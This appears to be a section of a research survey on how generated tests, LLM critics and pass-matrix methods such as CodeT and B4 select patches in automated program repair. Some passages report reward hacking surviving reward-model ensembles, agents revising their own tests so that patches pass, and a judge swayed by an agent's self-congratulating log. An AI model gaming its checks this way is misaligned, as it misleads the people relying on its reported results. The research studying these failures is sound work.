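A test must first be able to run. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) turned SWE-bench tasks into test-writing tasks and tried several methods on 276 of them. Only 49% of GPT-4's answers were valid when it had to write tests in the standard format for code changes, which requires exact line numbers. A less strict format raised this to 90%.

The test must then fail on the buggy version. This rule removes tests unrelated to the bug and tests that record the buggy output as correct. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) describes a strict version, in which the system rejects a patch if its accompanying test passes on the buggy code.

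A valid test must fail on the buggy version, but failing there doesn't show that the test is correct. With the four best methods that Mündler and colleagues tried, at least one generated test failed on the buggy version for 46% to 60% of the issues, but such a test also passed on the reference fix for only 15% to 19% of the issues. A test that expects the wrong output usually fails on the buggy version too, because the code produces neither that output nor the right one. Al Mamun and Uddin found a generated test that expects ten bytes of content from a five-byte buffer. No program can pass this test, so it would fail on any buggy version.

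*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) gives a subtler example from SymPy. When SymPy printed a fraction whose denominator was itself a fraction, it left out the brackets, so x/(1/c) came out as x/1/c, which is a different expression. The developers' fix restores the brackets. A wrong fix instead simplifies the expression first, so the faulty printing code never has to print a fraction of this kind. One generated test requires the simplified form, so it fails on the buggy version, passes on the wrong fix and fails on the developers' fix.

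*Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) describes running tests on the buggy version as enforcing the fail-to-pass criterion, but this checks only that the tests fail before the fix, not that they would pass after a correct one. As a partial safeguard, if patches keep failing the same test, the model considers whether its own expectation is wrong and can revise the test. This can prevent a correct patch from being rejected, but it can also weaken a correct test.

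### Failing for the right reason

The way a test fails on the buggy code gives some evidence of whether the test is correct. Ahmed and Shinnar (2025), in *Execution-Feedback Driven Test Generation from SWE Issues*, introduced the test generator e-Otter++ and examined 449 tests from a simpler version of it that used GPT-4o. Of the tests that stopped at a failed assertion on the buggy version, 50% passed on the reference fix. Of those that ended in an error, such as invalid syntax or a crash during set-up, only 9% did. Discarding the tests that end in an error therefore loses few good ones. Half of the remaining tests are still bad, because a wrong expected output also produces a failed assertion.

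A language model, which Ahmed and Shinnar call a critic, can make a finer judgement by reading the issue and the log of the failed test. Of 449 tests from an earlier generator, 31% were fail-to-pass. The GPT-4o critic approved 176 of the 449, and 72% of those were fail-to-pass. It rejected only 14 fail-to-pass tests.

The critic also rejected 128 of the developers' own 449 fail-to-pass tests, possibly because developers' tests often check details that the issue does not mention. The critic compares a test with the issue, so it cannot recognise a correct expectation that the issue leaves out, and it is unlikely to reject a wrong expectation that fits the issue's wording.

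### Running the changed lines

A test that never runs the repaired code provides no evidence about the repair. Mündler and colleagues measured the share of lines changed by the reference fix that ran more often after they added the generated tests to the existing ones. For their best method, the share was 69% on issues where the tests succeeded and 18% on the others.

A working system has to measure coverage on a candidate patch, which may have changed the wrong lines. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) also points out that a test can run a line without checking what it does. In the refinement experiment, coverage differed little between sound and overfitted patches.

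Some evaluations also require existing tests to keep passing when new ones are added, so good tests can be counted as failures. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) describes four generated tests for Catch2, a C++ testing framework, that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. One of Catch2's existing tests compares a summary of all test results with a saved copy. The four new tests changed the summary, so the existing test failed and the whole set counted as unsuccessful.

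### How e-Otter++ chooses a test

e-Otter++ combines these rules. It starts with ten prompts for each issue. Five vary how much of the relevant code the model sees, and the other five rewrite the issue, for example in simpler language or without its code snippets. Removing snippets helped with a SymPy issue whose author had used NumPy, a numerical library that SymPy did not have installed. The test based on the original text tried to use NumPy, too.

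Each prompt produces one test, which the model revises until the critic approves the way it fails, up to a limit of ten revisions. e-Otter++ then runs the ten tests on the buggy version and on five candidate patches from Agentless. It keeps the tests that fail on the buggy version and pass on at least one patch, prefers those that fail at an assertion, and breaks ties by coverage.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a test picked at random from the ten was fail-to-pass for 45% of the issues. Picking only from tests that passed on a candidate patch raised this to 62%, and the coverage rule added one more percentage point. At least one of the ten tests was fail-to-pass for 72% of the issues, compared with 58% for the first five prompts alone. The varied prompts also did better than repeating one prompt with more randomness. Rewriting an issue may lead the model to read it differently, but for 28% of the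 issues, none of the ten versions produced a fail-to-pass test.

The filter uses the candidate patches in place of the missing reference fix, and the results show that this usually works well. However, it cannot detect an error when the test and the candidate patches are based on the same misreading. For example, the SymPy test that requires the simplified form would pass this filter if one of the candidates was the wrong fix.

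### Tests that wrong patches also pass

Even a fail-to-pass test may not help with repair. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* measured this with 1,578 tests from four generators, including e-Otter++. It gave each test to the OpenHands agent with GPT-5-mini and compared the result with a run on the same issue without the test.

To grade the tests, they had a model write 280 variants of each reference fix, most designed to look right but leave the bug in place. Some variants hid the warning a test checked for, repaired only one of several faulty places, or treated the test's input as a special case. They called a fail-to-pass test "lax" if at least 20% of the variants passed it but failed the developers' test, and "rigorous" if fewer did. They called a test "misaligned" if it failed on the reference fix.

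| Test given to the agent | Cases | Resolved without it | Resolved with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% | +8.5 |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% | 0.0 |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% | −3.6 |

The loss from misaligned tests may be larger, since the separate results for the four generators average −5.5 points. Rigorous tests from e-Otter++ led to a gain of 6.4 points, lax ones to a loss of 3.4, and misaligned ones to a loss of 3.9.

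The gain from rigorous tests is partly built into the method, because a test counts as rigorous if it agrees with the developers' test, which also scores the patch. Such a test may sometimes help by revealing a detail that the hidden tests require but the issue leaves out. The result for lax tests does not have this problem, and it shows that a high fail-to-pass rate does not guarantee better repairs. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which covers 619 tasks and 82,579 candidate patches, also found that tests that recognise the reference fix may still be unable to tell other correct patches from wrong ones.

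### Hardening the test and the fix together

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* also examined cases where one agent writes both the test and the fix. Out of 433 issues, the fix was wrong on 166 and the test was not fail-to-pass on 120. If these errors were independent, both would occur on about 46 issues, but they occurred together on 86, a correlation of 0.42. The paper attributes the correlation to a shared misreading of the issue, though hard issues would also produce it. On the other 80 issues with a wrong fix, the test was fail-to-pass but evidently too lax to expose the agent's mistake.

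CoHarden, the paper's remedy, first has the agent write a test without touching the source code, so that the test cannot copy a mistake from the fix. The agent then revises the test and writes a fix. Next, a model makes up to 12 altered versions of the fix, and the system runs each one against the new test and the previous test. If more than 20% pass the new test but fail the previous one, the new test is too lax, so the system restores the original test, keeps the fix, and shows the agent examples of the altered versions that passed only the new test. It stops once the agent has changed the test without making it too lax, or after five rounds.

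The researchers removed each part in turn, again using GPT-5-mini.

| Version | Issues resolved | Tests that are fail-to-pass |
|---|---|---|
| Full CoHarden | 69.4% | 78.9% |
| Without writing the test first | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Without hardening | 61.0% | 82.6% |
| Without either | 61.4% | 72.7% |

Neither part helped much alone, but together they added eight points. With hardening, slightly fewer tests were fail-to-pass, but the agent resolved many more issues, as one would expect if hardening replaced lax tests with stricter ones. The agent reached only 63.8% after five rounds of general advice to review and improve its work, so extra attempts do not explain the whole gain. However, the hardening prompts also include advice to look for the root cause and for similar faults elsewhere in the code, and the experiments do not separate the effect of this advice from that of the altered fixes.

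With stronger models, CoHarden also did better than simpler joint writing, resolving 76.2% instead of 70.0% with GPT-5.4 and 78.7% instead of 70.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the improvement with GPT-5-mini came in the second round. The paper suggests that later rounds add little because the test increasingly checks for whatever the current fix already does. The system never compares the test or the fix with an independent reading of the issue. If the fix is wrong, one of its altered versions could be right, and the agent would then be under pressure to write a test that rejects the correct version.

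### Discarding patches that fail the tests

A repair system can withhold patches that fail a trusted test. Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent write both patches and tests, and kept a patch only if it passed every generated test. This more than doubled precision, to 47.8%, but kept only 20% of the correct patches.

Ahmed and Shinnar used tests from e-Otter++ to filter the patches of much stronger agents. For the best agent, which used Claude 4 Opus, filtering with tests written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised precision from 74.2% to 78.8% and kept 72.6% of the correct patches. Filtering with tests written by GPT-4o raised precision to 81.5% but kept only 57.7% of the correct patches. The table converts these results into rounded numbers per 100 patches, assuming that SWE-agent produced one patch for every issue.

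| Agent and tests | Correct patches kept | Wrong patches kept | Correct patches discarded | Wrong patches discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, own tests | 4 | 4 | 14 | 78 |
| Claude 4 Opus agent, tests by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 14 | 20 | 11 |
| Claude 4 Opus agent, tests by GPT-4o | 43 | 10 | 31 | 16 |

For SWE-agent, the filter discarded more than five wrong patches for each correct one. For the stronger agent, it discarded nearly two correct patches for each wrong one, although precision still rose. The filter is therefore worth using for SWE-agent if showing a wrong patch is more than about 0.2 times as bad as losing a correct one, but for the stronger agent only if it is more than about 1.8 times as bad. Tests must be more accurate to justify discarding a better agent's patches.

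### Declining bugs and judging patches at Google

In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026) use language models instead of generated tests to decide which patches Google's developers should see. Their main data are 174 bugs that people at Google reported. They had a repair agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro attempt each bug 20 times and scored the results with a developer's test withheld from the agent. A single attempt succeeded 11% of the time.

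Before any repair begins, the first filter uses a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to predict from the bug report whether the agent will succeed. The model's prompt includes guidelines, such as checking whether the report describes the problem clearly and points to the faulty code. The system attempts only bugs that the model gives at least a 50% chance of success.

The second filter judges finished patches. It first removes those that do not build, that break existing tests or whose last test run failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the bug report and the original versions of the files that the agent edited, and writes a fix specification, a list of properties that a correct fix should have. In a separate call, it compares the patch and its test results with the specification and returns a verdict. The system can accept every patch with a positive verdict, or only the quarter or tenth in which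 the model was most confident.

The table shows the effect of stricter filters. The last two columns are estimates, based on the reported rates, for a developer who sees one surviving patch per bug.

| Filters | Bugs with a patch to show | Success rate | Correct patches shown | Wrong patches shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 | 154 |
| Declining bugs | 39 | 21% | 8 | 31 |
| Also requiring a positive verdict | 33 | 29% | 10 | 23 |
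| Also requiring confidence in the top quarter | 25 | 35% | 9 | 16 |
| Also requiring confidence in the top tenth | 12 | 53% | 6 | 6 |

The strictest setting withholds nearly 150 wrong patches but also about 14 of the 20 correct ones, and it leaves 162 bugs without an answer. Much of the loss comes from the first filter, which declines bugs. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs in at least one of its 20 attempts, but the reported rates imply that this filter let through only 17 of those 47. The second filter also withholds many correct patches. Without the first filter, a randomly chosen correct patch had a 54% chance of passing the second if it needed only a positive verdict, 36% if it had to be in the top quarter, and 16% if it had to be in the top tenth.

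On these bugs, the model's verdict improved the success rate only when the model had a written specification. But Cambronero and colleagues warn that the specification "itself may be wrong" and mislead the judge. In their example, a report called for a different number format when a user spends points. The specification named the right method but did not limit the change to that case. The agent changed the format everywhere, and the patch passed even the strictest filter. The model also writes the specification from the files the agent chose to edit, so if the agent chose the wrong files, the specification may repeat that mistake.

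Results on two other sets of bugs suggest that the filter is most useful when there is no reliable test. For 198 Java crashes caused by missing values, the strictest setting raised the acceptance rate from 38% to 62%. Each report for 50 faults found by automatic checkers included a test that reproduced the bug, and half of the patches that passed it were correct. The strictest filter raised that share to 62% with a specification and 65% without one. Showing the developer four unfiltered patches that passed the test gave a 74% chance that at least one was correct, which was higher than for any filtered selection of four.

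### Better repairs with mostly wrong tests

Some evidence suggests that strict filtering of tests is unnecessary. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that expands the issue into a structured list of requirements, writes a patch from it and generates ten test scripts. The score is the share of scripts the patch passes. If the score is below 100%, the system revises the requirements and the tests and writes another patch, for up to four rounds. It then submits a patch based on the highest-scoring requirements.

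According to the paper, 23% of the scripts were correct after one round and 46% after four, although its detailed results average 22% and 44%. To count as correct, a script had to reproduce the bug, pass on the reference fix and contain only valid regression tests. Even so, REAgent with DeepSeek-V3.2 resolved 46 of 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 21 of 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 35 and 11 for the strongest competing agent. When Kuang and colleagues replaced the tests with an LLM judge, REAgent resolved 7.7 percentage points fewer issues on average across two models and three benchmarks.

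By contrast, self-written tests did harm in the experiment by Chen, Tao and colleagues, even though those from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more often correct than REAgent's. On HumanEval, most of the GPT-4o and Claude programs that failed the tests were correct, so revision broke more than it fixed. REAgent had more to gain from revision because it resolved only about a quarter of its issues with a single round. Even if all its patches had failed the tests, revision would have helped if it fixed wrong patches at just over a third of the rate at which it broke correct ones.

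REAgent also goes back to the requirements with the best score, whereas in the earlier experiment a revised program replaced the old one even if it was worse. A test that fails every patch lowers all the scores equally, so it does not affect the choice. Wrong tests lead to a bad choice mainly when they favour a particular wrong patch, as several tests based on the same misreading would.

It is also unclear how much of REAgent's improvement comes from the content of its tests. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and one round instead of four, it resolved 25.7% of the issues across the three benchmarks, while the strongest competitor resolved 24.7%. Most of REAgent's lead therefore came from the extra rounds, which that competitor did not get.

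REAgent also produced far more valid patches, meaning ones that could be applied to the code, with tests than with the LLM judge. Assuming one patch per issue, 175 of 468 valid patches (37%) resolved their issue with tests, compared with 129 of 320 (40%) with the judge. The advantage of testing may therefore have come from exposing malformed patches, which does not require a correct expected output. However, the extra valid patches may have been for harder issues, in which case the similar percentages would hide a real benefit from the tests.

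*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* provides a rough estimate of how accurate tests must be to help an agent that receives just one. Fail-to-pass tests raised the agent's resolved rate by 4.3 points on average, and misaligned tests lowered it by 3.6. At those rates, tests help overall if more than about 46% of them are fail-to-pass, or 30% if all the fail-to-pass tests are rigorous. REAgent's tests reach 46% only in the last round, so this calculation cannot explain all of REAgent's improvement. To find out whether the mostly wrong tests helped, researchers would need to give REAgent the same number of rounds with only a check that each patch is valid and an instruction to try again.

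## Choosing among many patches with many tests

The filters described so far check one test or one patch at a time. A system that generates many of both can also run every patch on every test and look for agreement, so that a few wrong tests do not decide the result. Agreement is good evidence when the patches and tests go wrong in different ways, but patches and tests based on the same misreading of the task also agree.

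### The pass matrix

A pass matrix has a row for each patch and a column for each test, and each cell shows whether that patch passes that test. *B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example for a function that should add two numbers. The paper deals with choosing among programs written from scratch, but the method is the same for patches.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Tests passed |
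|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 3 |
| Patch B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 3 |
| Patch C | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 4 |
| Patch D | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | 2 |

Patches A and B are correct, and so are tests 1, 2 and 3. Tests 4 and 5 have wrong expected results. The system has to choose a patch without this information, using only which tests each patch passes or fails.

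The simplest rule is to choose the patch that passes the most tests. Here that is patch C, which is wrong but passes both of the wrong tests.

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) groups patches that pass exactly the same tests, then scores each group by multiplying the number of patches in it by the number of tests they pass. A and B together score 2 × 3 = 6, C scores 1 × 4 = 4, and D scores 1 × 2 = 2, so CodeT chooses A or B. The rule assumes that correct patches behave alike and that wrong ones rarely pass the same set of tests by chance, an assumption also stated in *UCoder* (2025).

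Grouping can rank a correct program above a wrong one that passes more tests. In one HumanEval exercise, the program must check whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 generated tests, while 30 programs that wrongly accepted a number equal to the threshold passed 226. Ranking by the number of tests passed would put the wrong programs first, but CodeT scores the correct group about twice as high.

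### How B4 scores a group

CodeT's score is a rule of thumb. B4 uses Bayes' rule to estimate which patches and tests are most likely to be correct, given the pass matrix. It makes three assumptions:

- All correct patches pass the same tests, and a test is correct exactly when the correct patches pass it.
- The correctness of each patch and each test is an independent random draw.
- Whether a patch passes a test depends only on whether that patch and that test are correct.

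A correct patch then passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. The behaviour of wrong patches is random. The model has four unknown parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θx | Chance that a patch is correct |
| θy | Chance that a test is correct |
| θ1 | Chance that a wrong patch passes a correct test |
| θ0 | Chance that a wrong patch passes a wrong test |

B4 forms the same groups as CodeT. For each group, it supposes that the group's patches and the tests they pass are correct and that everything else is wrong. It then calculates how well this explains the matrix:

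B(n1 + 1, E1 − n1 + 1) × B(n0 + 1, E0 − n0 + β) × B(nx + α, N − nx + 1) × B(ny + α, M − ny + 1)

The group contains nx of the N patches, and these nx patches pass ny of the M tests. The other patches have E1 results on the supposedly correct tests, of which n1 are passes, and E0 results on the supposedly wrong tests, of which n0 are passes. B(a, b) is the Beta function, the integral of θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1) from 0 to 1. Each parameter has one Beta function, whose integral averages over the parameter's possible values because the true value is unknown.

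The settings α and β express beliefs held before seeing the matrix. A large α favours groups with many patches and tests, as CodeT does. A large β expresses the belief that wrong patches are unlikely to pass wrong tests. Chen, Hong and colleagues measured θ0 on HumanEval problems and found that most values were close to zero.

In the example, suppose that A and B are correct and set α and β to 10. C and D then pass three of their six runs on tests 1 to 3, and three of their four runs on tests 4 and 5. The score is

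B(4, 4) × B(4, 11) × B(12, 3) × B(13, 3) = 1.20 × 10⁻¹²

C scores 1.15 × 10⁻¹³ and D scores 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁵. B4 agrees with CodeT, and its score for A and B is about ten times its score for C.

### When the largest group shares a misreading

In another version of the example, patches A, B and C all implement the same misreading of the request, and tests 1, 2 and 3 all check for the results of that misreading. Patch D and tests 4 and 5 are correct.

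| | Tests 1–3 (wrong) | Tests 4–5 (correct) | Tests passed | CodeT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches A, B and C (wrong) | Pass | Fail | 3 each | 9 |
| Patch D (correct) | Fail | Pass | 2 | 2 |

Counting passes, CodeT and B4 all choose a wrong patch. With the same settings as before, B4 scores the wrong group about 200,000 times as high as the correct patch, D. D can be correct only if three wrong patches passed all three wrong tests, and B4 assigns those nine passes a very low probability. Even with α and β set to 1, which removes the built-in preferences, the wrong group scores about six times as high as D.

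No rule that uses only the pass/fail matrix can always identify the correct patches. Suppose three patches pass the same three tests and fail two others, while a fourth patch passes only those two. The matrix would be the same whether the three patches and their tests are correct or the fourth patch and its tests are. *ACES* (2026) gives a criterion for telling informative tests from misleading ones using the matrix alone, but any such criterion must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

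Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that misreading a problem can make wrong patches pass wrong tests. They suggest a larger β for models that often misread problems. But in their formula, a larger β means a stronger belief that wrong patches fail wrong tests, so it would make this error worse.

CodeT made this kind of mistake on another HumanEval exercise. The program had to sort an array in ascending or descending order, depending on whether "sum(first index value, last index value)" was odd or even. Four programs added up the whole array and passed 138 tests. Three correctly added only the first and last values and passed 158 tests. CodeT gave the two groups scores of 552 and 474, so it chose a wrong program. Counting only the tests passed would have favoured the correct ones.

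With the same model, an early version of OpenAI's Codex, CodeT ranked a wrong group first on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems even though the model had also written a correct program. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute about 20% of these cases to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, untested corner cases and missing imports, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the description. *EGSS* (2026) describes the same risk for repair agents as "consensus errors", in which several runs arrive at the same plausible but wrong fix.

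### The effect of more patches and more tests

B4's theorems show that counting passes, one of the simpler rules, becomes more reliable with more correct tests. As long as wrong patches sometimes fail correct tests, the chance of choosing a correct patch approaches 1 as the number of correct tests grows. But with a fixed set of tests, the rule's accuracy approaches zero as the number of wrong patches grows, because each additional one might pass as many tests as the correct patches do.

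CodeT can improve as the number of patches grows, but only if enough of them are correct. It scores each group of patches by multiplying the group's share of the total by the number of tests its patches pass. As patches are added, these shares settle at fixed values, so the chance of an error approaches 0 if the correct group has the highest score and 1 if a wrong group does.

Suppose 25% of patches are correct and pass two tests, while 50% misread the problem in the same way and pass three. Multiplying each share by the number of tests passed gives 0.5 for the correct patches and 1.5 for the wrong ones, so CodeT favors the wrong ones. As with resampling, generating a thousand more patches would not help, because it would only make CodeT more likely to choose a wrong patch.

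Under B4's assumptions, large groups of wrong patches that pass the same tests are unlikely. In the paper's main simulation, wrong patches pass 40% of correct tests and 10% of wrong ones. With nine correct tests and 21 wrong ones, the chance that a wrong patch passes one particular set of four correct tests and nothing else is about 1 in 4,600, so two wrong patches would seldom have the same results. But patches that share a misreading do have the same results, however many tests the system adds. B4 beat both simpler rules throughout the simulations, but the simulated data followed the independence assumptions, so the results don't cover shared errors.

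### Gains on short programs

These methods helped even though the same model wrote both the programs and the tests, because enough of the errors were scattered. With the strongest Codex model, CodeT raised the share of problems solved from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval and from 58.1% to 67.7% on MBPP.

Chen, Hong and colleagues compared the rules on HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, using five models that are now several generations old. They counted only problems for which the model had written both correct and wrong programs. The table gives some of their results, as the percentage of cases in which each rule chose a correct program. B4 uses the same settings in every row.

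| Model and benchmark | Random choice | Most tests passed | Largest group | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, HumanEval | 32.5 | 28.6 | 44.8 | 51.5 | 58.0 |
| Codex, HumanEval | 39.2 | 57.8 | 55.0 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, HumanEval | 65.3 | 58.2 | 80.4 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| Codex, APPS introductory | 36.2 | 46.4 | 41.6 | 59.5 | 63.7 |
| Codex, APPS competition | 7.9 | 16.8 | 3.1 | 17.3 | 25.2 |

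For CodeGen and DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, choosing the program that passed the most tests was worse than choosing at random. On the competition problems, where correct programs were rare, choosing from the largest group was also worse than choosing at random. B4 did best there, but it still chose a wrong program for about three quarters of the problems, even though every problem had a correct one available.

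Across all models and benchmarks, B4's success rate was on average 6.1% to 7.5% higher than CodeT's in relative terms, depending on B4's settings. On problems where fewer than half of the programs were correct, the gain was 10.1% to 12.0%. The largest relative gain was 50%, from 16.0% to 24.0%, on the hardest competition problems.

Newer results give less reason to prefer B4. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) compared it with a smoothed version of counting passes, using programs from Qwen3-235B. The smoothed count chose a correct program more often on BigCodeBench-Hard (35.4% against 33.2%) and on quantum programming exercises (63.2% against 60.6%), and the two methods tied on LeetCode problems. The smoothed count may have done better because newer models write correct tests more often, and counting passes relies on correct tests.

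Exact calculation does not improve B4's choices either. To save time, B4 considers only whole groups as candidates for being correct. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) replaced this shortcut with exact calculation under the same model. On 1,345 matrices from a separate archive, the exact method chose the same programs as B4 in all 4,035 comparisons at default settings. With 80 other sets of prior beliefs, the choice differed in only 85 of 107,600 comparisons. Of the changes that affected the expected success rate, four raised it and five lowered it. Improving on B4's choices therefore requires different assumptions or information from outside the matrix.

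### Different prompts and different models

A system can try to make errors more independent by varying the prompt or the model. Studies of LLM judges measure how far this works by converting a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole set.

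Changing the model helps more than changing the prompt. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. Even an unlimited number of judges would, by the formula, be equivalent to fewer than two independent judges if they came from one family, and fewer than three if they came from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. These judges assessed text, so the exact numbers may not apply to generated tests.

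Using several models to write the answers has a similar limit. On a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that splitting the attempts between two small models raised success by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the five expected if their failures were independent. Repair agents also fail on some of the same issues. In SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 issues were not resolved by any of 175 systems, though faulty hidden tests may explain some of these failures.

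### Tests for competing readings

A system can ask a model directly for different readings of a function's purpose, rather than relying on varied prompts to produce them. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning for Repair Based on Inferred Program Intent*, built AdverIntent-Agent, which uses GPT-4o to repair Java programs. The model first describes what the faulty function should do. The system then asks what else the function might be for if that description is wrong, and repeats the question until it has three readings.

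The model writes tests for its original reading, then reuses the inputs for each alternative reading and changes the expected results to match. If fewer than a third of the results change, the system rejects the alternative and asks for another. The model then writes patches for each reading and revises any that fail.

In one example, the function should count capital vowels at even positions in a string, starting from position 0. The model's original reading is to count capital vowels at any position. The alternatives are to count capital vowels at even positions, or vowels of either case at even positions. For the input `AeioOU`, the original reading gives 3 and the correct one gives 2, so a test with this input can tell them apart.

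AdverIntent-Agent cannot determine from the readings alone which one the developers intended, so it needs outside evidence. It starts with a developer's test that fails on the buggy version. Here the test expects 1 for `aBCdEf`. This rules out counting vowels of either case, which would give 2, but the other two readings both give 1, so a wrong patch passes the test along with the correct one. An agent working on an open issue usually lacks even such a test. If each reading has the same number of patches and tests, and each patch passes only its own reading's tests, CodeT's scores are tied.

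Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare three readings for each of 300 real bugs with the intent behind the developers' fixes. The original reading matched that intent for 62.0% of the bugs, and at least one of the three matched it for 81.7%. Using the alternative readings raised the number of correct repairs in this sample from 36 to 43.

The readings conflicted less than intended. For 55% of the bugs, GPT-4o judged that at least two of the three matched the developers' intent, and conflicting readings could not both match it.

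Of the 835 bugs in the second version of Defects4J, AdverIntent-Agent found patches that passed the developers' tests for 135 and correct patches for 77. Cigar, an earlier LLM repair tool, found them for 185 and 69 bugs, respectively. AdverIntent-Agent therefore repaired slightly more bugs and produced far fewer misleading patches. Its generated tests removed overfitting patches for 12 bugs. Ye and colleagues also suggest showing the readings to a developer, who can choose between short descriptions more easily than between patches.

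### Ensembles of reward models

Research had already found that combining several imperfect reward models leaves their shared errors in place. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) proposed optimising a language model against several reward models instead of one. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), its methods included using the lowest score and accounting for how much the scores varied. With these methods, an answer that exploits a weakness in only one reward model gains little.

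Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models outperformed single reward models. The ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors.

Disagreement between judges does not reveal these shared errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the judges' scores alone cannot identify an error they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores match those accurate judges would give a better answer. The same ambiguity arises in the pass matrix, where a misreading shared by patches and tests looks like a correct reading. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting shared errors requires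 an outside measure of quality or further assumptions about the errors.

They also tested five judges on mathematics problems, with 32 answers per problem from a small model. Averaging the scores of all five judges selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than a single judge did on average. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Other ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest or giving less weight to judges with correlated errors, did not do significantly better than averaging.

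### Combining tests with learned judges

Repair systems for real repositories now often combine generated tests with other evidence. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) ranks patches by how many existing regression tests they pass, then runs a selected subset of 40 generated tests on the highest-ranked ones. CodeMonkeys uses generated tests and a model that chooses among the patches, according to *LatentSift* (2026).

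In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured how much generated tests and a model's judgment each help in choosing a patch. They generated 26 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified and trained one model to write tests and another to judge patches. The judge reads the agent's log and final patch, then estimates the probability that the patch is correct.

| How the system chose a patch | Issues resolved |
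|---|---|
| One patch, with no choice | 34.4% |
| Learned judge alone | 42.8% |
| Regression and generated tests | 43.7% |
| Judge and regression tests | 47.4% |
| Judge, regression tests and generated tests from Agentless | 48.8% |
| Judge, regression tests and generated tests from the trained model | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

In the combined method, the judge first keeps only the patches it rates highest. From these, the system keeps the ones that do best on the regression tests, then chooses the one that passes the most generated tests, using the judge's score to break ties. This recovered just over half of the possible gain from choosing among the patches, while the tests alone and the judge alone each recovered less than a third.

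The tests and the judge had different weaknesses. On most issues, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and wrong patches, so many patches were tied. For a small share of issues, some tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. The judge could separate tied patches, but it relied partly on the agent's own comments. In one case, it accepted a wrong SymPy patch after giving much of its attention to passages such as "Great! The fix works." But its success rate fell from 42.8% to 37.6% without the agent's log, so the comments also contained useful information.

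The benefit came from combining different kinds of evidence, not from using unrelated model families, since the patch writer, the test writer and the judge all came from Qwen coding models. Regression tests, whose expected results come from developers, raised the judge's result by 4.6 percentage points, and generated tests added another 3.6.

Adding tests helped more than adding patches. With 16 patches per issue, the combined method resolved 47.6% of issues. Five more patches raised this to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test writer raised it to 49.3%.

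A system can apply a judge more strictly as the number of patches grows, even if the judge does harm when there is only one. Using patches and scores from *R2E-Gym*, Iyengar calculated that a system should use a lenient threshold with two patches and a stricter one with four or more. Given one correct and one wrong patch for the same issue, the judge scored the correct one higher about 75% of the time.

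More recent judges sometimes select better patches than generated tests do. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote either tests or a rubric, a list of criteria for a good fix. GPT-5 scored each patch against the rubric without running the patch. With 16 patches per issue, selecting by rubric instead of by tests raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved from 33.6% to 40.6% for one Qwen3 model and from 49.0% to 54.2% for another. A rubric does not require an exact expected output, but a model that misreads the issue can repeat the mistake in the rubric, as it can in tests.

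*SWE-World* (2026) trained a judge to predict a detailed test report before deciding whether a patch is correct. Using this judge to choose among eight patches raised the resolved rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier judges, one of them from *R2E-Gym*, reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same patches. *SWE-World* attributes the difference to the predicted report, which makes the judge work through the patch's behaviour instead of giving only a score.

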